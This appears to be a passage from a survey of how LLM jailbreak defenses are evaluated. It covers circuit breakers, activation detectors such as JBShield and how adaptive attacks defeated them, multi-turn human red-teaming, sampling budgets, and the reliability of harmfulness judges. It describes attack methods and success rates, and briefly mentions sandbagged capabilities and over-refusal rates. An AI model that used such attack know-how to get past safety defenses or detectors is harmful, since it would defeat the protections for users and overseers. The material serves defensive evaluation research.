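Zou and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked both with HarmBench requests. They graded the answers with HarmBench's classifier and checked its output by hand. The table gives the ASR before and after rerouting for eight of their ten tests.

| Attack | Access it needs | Mistral | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct request | Prompts | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
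| Jailbreaks written by people | Prompts | 77.4% → 6.8% | 8.3% → 0.0% |
| PAIR, in which a language model revises its prompts after each reply | Prompts | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| TAP-Transfer, automatically written prompts | Prompts | 85.8% → 17.5% | 17.4% → 2.1% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | Weights | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| Prefilling | Start of the answer | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
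| Optimized input embeddings | Weights | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| Pushing activations away from refusal | Activations | 73.7% → 6.2% | 91.2% → 8.7% |

Average ASR over all ten tests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3, while scores on standard capability tests dropped by less than 1%. Cygnet, an extended version of the Llama-3 model, combined circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Its ASR was 0.0% on every attack except the embedding attack, which reached 7.9%.

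These tests gave the attacker much more access than most papers on refusals do, but the attacks were all existing methods that took no account of the defense's rerouting. Zou and colleagues call them "unseen", meaning that none were used in training. The prefilling attack used one generic opening, changed only to name the request, and the researchers note that request-specific openings can work better.

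Their stated threat model covers an attacker who tries to get content the model should never produce in a single-turn conversation. They are less consistent about embedding access. They cite embedding attacks as a proxy for the worst case in the introduction, but call them "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs" in a table caption.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" calls its method "attack-agnostic", but one of its experiments shows that the protection depends on which harms the training data covers. A separate model was trained on each of six categories of harm. Each model resisted attacks best in its own category, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalized better to other categories than training on cybercrime alone. Developers who use rerouting therefore still have to anticipate the kinds of harmful answer, though not every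 prompt.

Early outside testers questioned how much circuit breakers increase refusals of harmless requests. Zou and colleagues had measured refusals on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3, well below Claude 3 Opus's 20.6%. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, used OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look risky, and found a rise from 4% to 38.5%. A commenter on their post repeated the WildChat test on 200 requests and found a rise from 5.5% to 9%, close to the original result. The WildChat and OR-Bench results can both be right, since rerouting mostly affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

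Thompson and Sklar also objected that the original attacks all searched for prompts that would make one particular opening of the model's response likely. This is true of GCG and the embedding attack, but not of prompts written by people. They found the model moderately vulnerable when the search aimed at a different opening, and highly vulnerable to an attack guided by its internal activations. The first finding is weak evidence because they chose the new opening and tested it on the same single example.

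### Attackers who can set the embeddings

A language model first converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who can only type prompts is limited to the embeddings of existing tokens, but one who runs the model can replace them with any numbers, including ones that match no token. This attacker can adjust the input in tiny steps along the gradient, as in attacks on image models, and avoids the search over discrete tokens that makes GCG unreliable.

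In July 2024, a month after the circuit breaker paper, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler reran the embedding attack on the released models with three simple changes. One was a different optimizer, because the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate. Without further tuning, the changes raised the ASR from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 100% on Llama-3. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) treats this result as part of the standard that any new representation-level defense should meet.

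Of the re-evaluations of circuit breakers, this one separates the causes most clearly. The attacker had the same access as in the original test, and a better optimizer does not require knowing how rerouting works, so the rise of 84 points on Mistral and 90 on Llama-3 comes almost entirely from better tuning. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in the evaluation of Mixup Inference, where a poorly built attack made an image defense look strong.

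Defenders correctly point out that this attack is irrelevant to a hosted model such as Cygnet, because companies do not let customers submit raw embeddings through an API. But Zou and colleagues also released the weights of their Mistral and Llama-3 models, and anyone who downloads those can submit raw embeddings. They can also fine-tune the models, which the original paper did not test.

The second reply is that the improved attack also reached 100% success on the undefended models, so the test cannot show whether the defended models were harder to break. The result shows that the defense gave no protection against this attacker at this budget, but it does not prove that rerouting is useless. Reporting how many optimization steps it took to break each model would have been more informative, because one could have taken far longer than the other.

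Some attackers with access to the weights have less success. In the original tests, pushing the model's activations away from refusal, a method related to abliteration, succeeded on 8.7% of requests to the defended Llama-3 model, compared with 91.2% without the defense. Removing a model's tendency to refuse does not undo the rerouting, which acts on harmful text whether or not the model has refused.

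*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a related result for a different problem, recovering an ability that a model has been trained to hide unless the prompt contains a password. Copying a fixed pattern of activations into the model recovered 99% of the hidden ability, but none of it after the researchers added rerouting. Fine-tuning and the other methods they tried recovered at most 19%. The rerouting acts each time the model processes text, so later layers undo a fixed change made in an earlier one.

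The researchers claim only that the fixed interventions they tested fail to break circuit breakers, and they note that embedding attacks optimized separately for each input succeed. Their fine-tuning result is harder to apply here because it concerns an artificial lock on a skill. It does not show how long circuit breakers would protect refusals from someone training on harmful answers.

### Attackers with only a chat window

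People using an ordinary chat interface have far less access to a model than Schwinn and Geisler had, but they can attack it over several turns of conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers to try 240 HarmBench requests against four defenses built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The red teamers could not see output probabilities, prefill answers or edit the model's earlier replies. Up to three red teamers worked independently on each request, with up to 30 minutes each. An answer counted as a success only if it satisfied the red teamer, a second person and GPT-4o.

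The researchers also ran six automated attacks, two of which had access to the weights, against the three defenses with public weights. In the combined column below, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Defense | Best automated attack | Six attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training, which trains against changes to activations | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
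| DeRTa, which trains refusals at later positions in an answer | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0.0%, from Zou and colleagues | Not tested | 70.4% |

Rerouting held up best of the four defenses against human attackers. Cygnet did worse than plain rerouting, although it had looked stronger in every automated test, so the automated tests ranked the two in the wrong order. Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing the human and automated attack success rates, partly because their Cygnet tests may have used a different system prompt from the original tests.

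The human attackers had less access to the model than the automated attackers that had its weights, so extra access cannot explain their success. But they could use several turns, which the original tests did not allow, and 91.6% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations, so the human result falls outside their threat model. It mainly shows how little of ordinary use that threat model covers.

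*D-Judge* (2026) gives some idea of how much the extra turns contribute by themselves. It reports results for five automated multi-turn attacks on the same base model, none adapted to circuit breakers. Their average ASR on HarmBench was 45.6% without a defense and 17.0% with circuit breakers. The gap between 17.0% and the 51.7% that people achieved suggests that human skill and persistence mattered as much as the number of turns, although the two studies counted successes differently.

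The red teamers also learned about the defense while attacking it. Several reported that particular terms, rather than the harmful subject itself, seemed to trigger gibberish, and one found that a general question about doctors could do so. A conversation usually could not be recovered after a reply turned to gibberish, but they could start a new one. Keywords cannot be the whole explanation, because a commenter on Thompson and Sklar's post found that the defended model also rejected harmful requests translated into French and a harmful request that used only a euphemism.

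Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers, using the attacker they trained by reinforcement learning. This attacker had similar access to PAIR, which reached 7.5% on Llama-3 in the original tests, so access explains little of the difference. But the learned attacker also had the methods section of the defense paper and a budget of 160 attempts per request. Nobody has run it against circuit breakers without the paper or with PAIR's budget, so the effects of knowledge and effort have not been separated.

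Nasr and colleagues discuss circuit breakers alongside defenses that train on known attacks, and they conclude that such training fails against new ones. This explanation doesn't fit circuit breakers well, because rerouting trains on harmful answers and is designed not to depend on particular attack prompts. A more likely cause is that the training didn't cover enough kinds of harmful text, since the single-category models did much worse on other kinds of harm. The 100% result holds whatever the cause, and the attack did not use the embedding access that Zou and colleagues considered unrealistic.

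### Reading activations and the JBShield re-evaluation

Other representation-level methods monitor activations for signs of harm instead of changing them. Zou and colleagues also tested this approach, training small classifiers on activations from their two data sets and stopping the answer whenever a classifier flagged a token as harmful. On Llama-3, the better classifier cut the average ASR over five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. Zou and colleagues note that the attacker in this test did not know about the classifier and did not optimize against it.

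That condition matters, because detectors of this kind have often failed against attackers who took them into account. One example, JBShield, reads a model's activations after the model processes a request, scores them for two concepts, harmful content and jailbreaking, and flags the request if both scores are high. A second component can adjust the activations to steer the model toward a safe answer. JBShield's developers reported an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even for an attack modified to target the defense. But they did not describe that attack's objective in detail, and no public code for it existed when Derya and Sunar re-tested the defense in 2026.

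Derya and Sunar state their own threat model in full:

- **Goal:** an unsafe answer to a HarmBench request that the detector doesn't flag.
- **Access:** the weights, activations and gradients of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacker may add a suffix to the request, but cannot change the weights or the data that the defender used to set up the detector.
- **Knowledge:** everything about JBShield, including its thresholds.
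- **Budget:** 600 optimization steps per request.
- **Success:** a judge model rates the answer unsafe, and the detector misses the request.

This describes someone attacking a company that runs a publicly available model behind a detector, not someone running the model at home.

The statement makes it possible to isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge of the detector. Derya and Sunar first ran an attack that targeted the model's refusals and ignored JBShield, and it succeeded at most 6.1% of the time. An attack that also accounted for the detector, with the same access and step limit, reached 53.4%, or 30.7% with JBShield's second component switched on. When they set up JBShield again with different amounts of data, the success rate against the detector alone ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

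Derya and Sunar define ASR as a share of all harmful requests, but their tables divide by the number of requests for which the search produced a candidate suffix. The best setting produced candidates for 88 of 100 requests, so 53.4% corresponds to 47 of the 100 requests and 30.7% to 27. These rates are still far above the 0% that JBShield's developers had reported.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector, RTV, which compares activations across three layers and five token positions, and attacked it with full knowledge of its design. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. It used an average of 514.5 of the 600 steps allowed, so many searches evidently reached the limit before succeeding. Doubling the limit would show whether the 7% success rate is due to the detector's robustness or the step limit. Derya and Sunar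 tested only one model and did not try embedding attacks, which they list as future work.

RTV also flagged only 58% of PAIR's prompts and 72% of those from another published attack, AutoDAN, while JBShield flagged 77% and 97%. An attacker who can choose the method would try those two attacks first, so the 7% from the adaptive attack isn't the worst case for RTV, even though an undefended Llama-3 would refuse many of the prompts that RTV misses.

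A detector's threat model also has to be read alongside its false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything stops every attack. RTV caught all 164 prompts made to fool JBShield when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms, but only 81.1% of them when it allowed 1%. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four models and twelve families of jailbreak. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to real user prompts. One recent detector, MTK, wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the model.

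Resetting the thresholds using real traffic fixed the false alarms but exposed families of attack that the detectors mostly missed. Summary scores had hidden these misses because the usual one, AUROC, measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts over all thresholds, including many that no company would use. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false-alarm rate on realistic traffic and the detection rate for each family of attack at a strict threshold.

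## Query, sampling and compute budgets

Someone who can't change a model's weights can still keep asking, as the attacker with 160 attempts per request did against circuit breakers. Attackers who fine-tune a model spend training steps and examples. Attackers who only send text can spend:

- queries, or target calls, which are the answers they obtain from the model under attack, including refusals;
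- samples, which are repeated answers to the same prompt;
- turns, which are the messages they send within one conversation;
- optimization steps, each of which can take hundreds of queries;
- calls to other models that write or score the attacks;
- time and money.

A paper that limits an attacker's query, sampling or compute budget may leave another of these unlimited. For example, an attacker using GCG can make 256,000 queries to a downloaded copy of a model and then need only one query to a company's hosted version.

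### The repeated-try calculation

If each try at a request has a 0.005 probability of getting a harmful answer (once in 200 tries on average) and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in $N$ tries is $1-(1-0.005)^N$.

| Tries | 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 63% | 99% |

If every request in a test set were like this one, a tester would correctly report an ASR of about 0.5% after trying each request once, and 99% for the same model after trying each 1,000 times.

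Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran this kind of test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model in which Qi and colleagues had studied shallow alignment. They sent it 50 harmful requests from AdvBench with the wording unchanged. With one answer per request, none succeeded under any of three judges. They then drew 100 answers per request at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default randomness setting. The ASR rose to 100% under a keyword check, 80% under a classifier and 50% under a language model that scored how useful each answer was. One of the researchers read the answers and informally put the figure at about 42%. Even at the lowest of these figures, a single refusal was a poor guide to what the model would do if asked repeatedly. A success rate of about 0.7% per try on every request would be enough to produce the 50% ASR.

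Repeated sampling can get past a refusal that depends mainly on the first few tokens, because a model that picks its tokens at random will occasionally pick a different opening and continue from it. Recovery training should reduce this risk, and Qi and colleagues' results against a decoding attack that keeps the worst of several answers suggest that it does. But for prefilling with five-token openings, they report only an average ASR over three runs, 2.8%. With 100 samples per request, the ASR could be anywhere from 2.8% to 94%, depending on how the risk is spread across requests.

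### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that each try is a separate attempt. A model running at temperature 0 always picks the most probable token, so repeating a request adds nothing. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated sampling, one arm of the experiment contained a single attempt copied many times. Every stored answer was genuine, so reading them did not reveal the fault. The team raised the temperature, reran everything and now recommends dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of tries. In the rerun, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

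The formula also overstates the ASR of a whole test set when some requests are harder than others, as in the earlier example of two hypothetical defenses with the same 10% ASR.

Estimating a separate probability for each request leads to the opposite error. A request that succeeds on average once in 200 tries has a 61% chance of not succeeding in the first 100, and the tester would then record it as safe at any budget. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They ran three attacks on two models with 159 HarmBench requests and used the first 100 tries to predict the ASR after 1,000. The request-by-request estimate was off by 12.04 points on average and was never too high.

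Their own method assumes that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. For large budgets, this gives

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where ASR@$N$ is the share of requests broken within $N$ tries, $n$ is the number of tries in the test, and $\alpha$ comes from fitting the distribution to the test results. The share of unbroken requests shrinks faster when $\alpha$ is larger. With an ASR of 60% after 100 tries and an $\alpha$ of 0.4, the formula predicts about 84% after 1,000. The average error of this method was 1.66 points. The value of $\alpha$ belongs to one combination of attack, model and judge, so a developer who adds a defense has to fit it again.

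Attacks that revise their prompts after each reply violate the assumption in another way, because later attempts benefit from earlier ones. The assumption can also fail in the defender's favor, when a company closes the account of someone who keeps sending suspicious requests.

All of these calculations count a request as broken if any try succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter count, in which every try must succeed. After ten tries, a request that succeeds half the time will almost certainly count as broken under the first rule and almost certainly not under the second. The stricter count measures how reliable an attack is, so a defense can score well on it and still eventually answer any attacker who keeps retrying.

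### Attacks compared at the same number of calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-tested eleven published attacks that need no access to the weights, giving each the same number of target calls per request. They counted every answer from the target, including refusals and answers used to warm up an attack, and stopped at the first success. The table shows the ASR for four attacks on 100 requests, averaged over five models from Meta and OpenAI. Best-of-N sends randomly altered copies of a prompt, while the other three use a language model to write their prompts.

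| Target calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

PAIR beat Best-of-N at five calls but trailed it by 24 points at 100 calls. Resampling the requests did not change the overall shape of the curves, but some of the gaps at individual budgets were within the margin of error.

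He and colleagues chose target calls because every such attack uses them, companies limit them, and anyone can count them. They counted calls to the attacker's own model separately. To succeed on 60% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call and an average of 17.5 attacker calls, while PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7.1 attacker calls. Which attack is better depends on whether the attacker is short of access to the target or of computing power. With an open-weight model, nobody limits target calls, so total computation is the better measure. They acknowledge that their count leaves out token use, prices and the human work of writing templates.

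None of the five models had an added defense, but the method would change how a developer reports deep alignment. The developer would plot ASR against the number of calls, with one curve from before recovery training and one from after, instead of reporting a single ASR for each. If the curves are far apart at five calls but meet at 100, the training has delayed the attacker, and if they stay apart, it has stopped some attacks.

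The undefended curve also needs the same budget as the defended one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving unmodified requests as many tries as the attack gets, so that readers can separate the effect of the attack from that of the extra tries.

### Reporting every configuration

An attack usually has settings, such as a prompt template or a number of rounds, and papers tend to publish the result for the best combination. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) recommends that researchers report the best result, the mean over all the configurations they tried, and the share of requests for which at least one configuration succeeded. The paper tests nine configurations of PAIR and 36 of an attack that sends requests in a cipher, using 100 HarmBench requests.

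| Attack and model | Best configuration | Mean | Broken by any configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Cipher on Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Cipher on Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The researchers also define a sensitivity score, which is the difference between the best and mean results across configurations, divided by the best result. It is 0.43 for PAIR on Mistral-7B and 0.80 for the cipher attack on the same model. The score depends on which configurations the researchers include, so adding a dozen useless ones lowers the mean and raises the score without changing the attack.

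Maple and colleagues argue that different configurations break different requests, so even the best one understates what an attacker who tries them all can reach.

However, an attacker who tries 36 configurations also makes 36 times as many attempts, and this study did not separate the effect of varying the configuration from the effect of trying more often. With one round of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. Three independent attempts with those success rates would together succeed on 49% of requests, and the three templates together succeeded on 48%. Running the best template three times would have shown whether using different templates works better than repeating one.

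For deep alignment, attack configurations differ in the wording, length and position of the harmful text that the attacker forces into the answer. Struppek and colleagues' two figures for Qwen3-Next Thinking show how far the best single opening can fall short of all the openings combined. A developer who claims that a model recovers from openings of up to 100 tokens would have to list the openings tested and count every request on which the model failed under at least one of them.

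### Cost per success

A defense that doesn't stop attackers may still make them work harder. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to assess the whole conversation for signs of manipulation before each reply. Against seven attacks that unfold over several turns, the average ASR fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. They then computed the attacker's cost per success,

$$\hat c=\frac{\bar b}{\text{ASR}},$$

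where $\bar b$ is the average effort spent per request, including requests where the attack failed. Dividing the defended model's cost by the undefended model's gives a ratio, which ranged from 3.1 for an attack called AMA to 122 for one called ICON.

The ratio of 122 is sensitive to small changes in the number of successes. Miah and colleagues tested 120 requests, so ICON's ASR of 1.7% on the defended model corresponds to two successes. One more success would have cut the ratio to about 81, and one fewer would have doubled it. With no successes, the cost per success would have had no finite value, and the tester could have reported only a lower limit. ICON, unlike AMA, was also one of the five attacks that supplied TRACE's training conversations.

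Effort is counted in turns for some attacks and in whole attempts or rounds of search for others, so a ratio of 12 for one attack need not represent more work than a ratio of 6 for another. The ratio also does not account for attackers who adapt. Miah and colleagues note that someone who knew the format of TRACE's assessments could try to work around them, but they did not test this.

In a separate experiment, they varied the number of attempts with a single-turn attack, AutoDAN-Turbo.

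| Attempts | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| With TRACE | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% |

The defended model's rate was still rising at ten attempts. If it kept rising at the same pace per attempt, it would reach about 91% after 50 attempts, the level the undefended model reached after ten. The real curve would probably flatten as only the harder requests remained, but the experiment stopped too early to show this.

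For prefix recovery, a cost ratio would compare how many samples an attacker needs after a given opening, before and after the training.

### Conversation length as a budget

Even an attacker with only chat access can send more than one message. Li and colleagues, who hired people to attack circuit breakers and three other defenses, argue that single-turn tests use an insufficient threat model because people normally use chat models over several turns.

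They also point out that refusal training often uses short, single-turn conversations. A model can learn to recover late in an answer without learning to notice that a conversation has drifted toward harm. DeRTa, the only one of the four defenses that trains refusals deeper into the answer, did worst against the human attackers. Single-turn automated attacks also did well against it, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. But it does show that a defense that trains deeper refusals still needs to be tested in multi-turn conversations.

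Li and colleagues limited each person's time but not the number of messages or tokens. They note that a real attacker probably wants a few answers rather than 240 and could spend much longer on each. Successful attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes against rerouting and 17.3 minutes against latent adversarial training, although people broke rerouting less often. These averages leave out the time spent on failed attacks, so they understate the total time spent per success.

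Turns and conversations are separate limits. Crescendo, one of the attacks on TRACE, was allowed three conversations of up to ten turns each, or at most 30 messages per request. The protocol from He et al. sends only the current prompt with each call and does not yet cover conversations. Counting each turn as one call to the target model would put single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same scale, although later calls process more text. A claim that a model recovers from forced openings in a single exchange should therefore state that limit or report the ASR by number of turns.

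### Fixed and unlimited budgets

A fixed budget lets researchers compare defenses and repeat each other's tests at a known cost. The choice of budget also affects the result, as PAIR and Best-of-N show, and a defense that mainly delays attackers will look best under a small budget. Stating the budget in dollars, as some leaderboards do, makes it easier to judge whether the limit is realistic. At one cent per answer, the 1,000 tries in the first table would cost $10.

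An unlimited budget suits a claim that a defense holds against any attacker, which is why Nasr and colleagues assume a large one. But unlimited repeated sampling makes every model look equally unsafe. A model gives some probability to almost any text unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, so enough tries will eventually produce a harmful answer. An attacker with the weights can change those settings.

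Publishing the attack success rate (ASR) at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries lets readers compare defenses at any point on the curve and see whether it is still rising at the end. If it is, the results support a claim only up to the largest number of tries tested, unless a rate limit would stop an attacker there.

Running 1,000 tries on each of 300 requests means judging 300,000 answers. Feng and colleagues' method could cut that to 30,000 by extrapolating from 100 tries per request. The extrapolation predicts only what more tries of the same attack would achieve, so it can't replace an attack designed to break the defense.

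## Harmfulness judges and success criteria

Nearly every published attack success rate (ASR) relies on automated judges, because few teams could pay people to read 300,000 answers. Judges have different success criteria and error rates, and either difference can be larger than the effect of the defense being tested.

### Four definitions of success

Suppose an attacker asks a model for a program that secretly records what someone types. The model warns that such programs are often illegal, then writes one and explains each part. The code looks plausible but has a mistake that stops it from running. Four common criteria treat this answer differently.

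| Criterion | What it asks | Result for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal keyword | Is the answer free of phrases on a list of typical refusals? | Attack failed, if "illegal" is on the list |
| Classifier | Did the model clearly attempt the harmful task? | Attack succeeded |
| Graded score | How specific and convincing is the answer? | Perhaps 0.75 out of 1 |
| Human view of usefulness | Could the attacker use it? | Attack failed |

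The keyword check and the person reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons. The right criterion depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wanted a working program didn't get one. But a developer who wants to know whether safety training held should still count the attack as a success, because a more capable model would have written code that runs. HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) counts any clear attempt by the model as a success, even an incorrect one, so that a model does not look safe just because it is incompetent.

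### What keyword checks miss

Keyword lists for detecting refusals can be broad. The list in *The Cost of Thinking* (2025), a study of jailbreak risk, has more than 40 entries, including "never", "is not", "dangerous" and "harmful". A long set of harmful instructions will probably contain at least one of these, so a check of the whole answer would record a refusal. The opposite error is also common, because any text without a listed phrase counts as a successful attack, even if it is nonsense or off topic.

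In the prefilling test from *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the 50 tokens after the forced opening. This rule misses later refusals. It also counts a model as safe if it writes "I cannot stress this enough" in the middle of harmful advice, or if it refuses and then continues the harmful answer.

The evaluation of prompt attacks checked the defended models' answers every 25 tokens and counted an attack as successful if no check triggered a refusal. This measures whether the defense reacted, so an attack counts as a failure if the defense stops an answer after 400 tokens of usable instructions, even though the attacker already has them. An attack also counts as a success if the model rambles harmlessly and the defense correctly does nothing.

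### The HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT

Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to create the HarmBench classifier, which answers yes or no. Its instructions, reprinted in *Don't Say No* (2024), exclude vague or very short responses and require actual code when the request is for code. Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the length of the responses it judges at 512 tokens, because length had greatly changed the results under keyword matching.

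StrongREJECT gives each answer a graded score instead of sorting answers into categories. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* after finding that many reported jailbreaks produced empty answers. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

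StrongREJECT asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal, then how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. It rescales the two grades to run from 0 to 1 and computes

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

If the keystroke program gets 5 for specificity and 3 for conviction, the rescaled grades are 1 and 0.5, so its score is 0.75. Under the rubric, which Nguyen and colleagues reprint, the judge should choose the higher grade when in doubt. A second version of StrongREJECT is a small model, Gemma 2B, that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned on about 15,000 answers graded with the rubric.

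Souly and colleagues then paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from 17 jailbreak methods and used the median rating for each answer. The table compares the judges with those ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the 17 methods matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error | Rank correlation |
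|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a five-point scale | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| Judge from the PAIR attack | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

The negative correlation for keywords means that the methods best at suppressing refusals tended to be the ones people found least useful. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks often damage a model's abilities along with its safety training.

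The best judges owe much of their advantage to recognizing worthless answers. On answers that people rated above zero, the judges' average errors were much closer together, at 0.196 for the StrongREJECT rubric, 0.212 for the GPT-4 judge and 0.239 for the HarmBench classifier. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found something similar in a comparison of six judges. StrongREJECT was among the best and the HarmBench classifier was competitive, but precision fell on a collection that left out refusals and focused on ambiguous answers.

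### A test in which judges did little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much less favorable test. The team used 100 HarmBench requests to run five attacks on four open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The attacks were plain requests with repeated sampling, GCG, a version of GCG whose search is guided by a judge's verdicts, PAIR and Best-of-N. People rated the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful, and the team compared these labels with the verdicts of the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

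On a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time on the larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold did not help. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B, which covers all thresholds, was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

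The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in one place and 6,442 in another. The team labeled 2,370 answers and hired labelers rated 4,272, which adds up to 6,642. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the set and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when 1,437 of 6,642 is about 22%. The balanced subset confirms this, because it uses 1,373 harmful answers, nearly all of those available.

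Schwinn and colleagues had people label only answers that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5. By the corrected percentages, about four in five of those answers were harmless. The human standard was not especially strict, since labelers rated whether the model was trying to comply, and incorrect instructions could still count as harmful.

That filter also limits what the study shows. Labeling everything would have been wasteful, since Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and most fail. But nobody read the answers that StrongREJECT rated safe, so the study can't measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed. The filter also removed the plain refusals, which every judge gets right, and kept the answers that had already misled one judge and are likely to mislead others. If a judge sorts 900 easy answers perfectly and is right on 55 of 100 doubtful ones, its overall accuracy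 is 95.5%, but a study that kept only the doubtful ones would report 55%.

This explains how the same HarmBench classifier could be 90.1% accurate on 596 answers in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026). Those answers came from HarmBench's own validation set and were more typical of what the classifier was built for. Schwinn and colleagues' "coin flip" describes judges only on contested answers. Those answers still matter most for an ASR, because a false alarm on one of them is enough to count the request as broken.

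### Correcting a reported ASR

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. If a judge flags 40 answers out of 100 and people find 20 of those harmful, precision is 0.5, and correcting for it lowers the reported ASR from 40% to 20%. Schwinn and colleagues recommend this correction, and in one of their comparisons Best-of-N had the highest ASR before it and the lowest afterwards.

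Precision accounts only for false alarms. Correcting for missed harm as well gives

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{true}}=\text{ASR}_{\text{reported}}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

If the judge also missed five harmful answers among the other 60, recall is 20/25, or 0.8, and the true ASR is 25%.

Gao's test shows how much recall can matter because people labeled all 596 answers, including those the judges passed as safe, and found about 45% harmful. Gao tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models given a short grading prompt. The last two columns are calculated from Gao's precision and recall figures.

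| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR it would report | After the precision correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the classifier but makes the underestimate slightly worse for the other three judges. Gao did not tune the grading prompt, so better wording might have raised their recall. Larger judges can also disagree. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, two recent safety judges produced ASRs about 30% apart on the same models.

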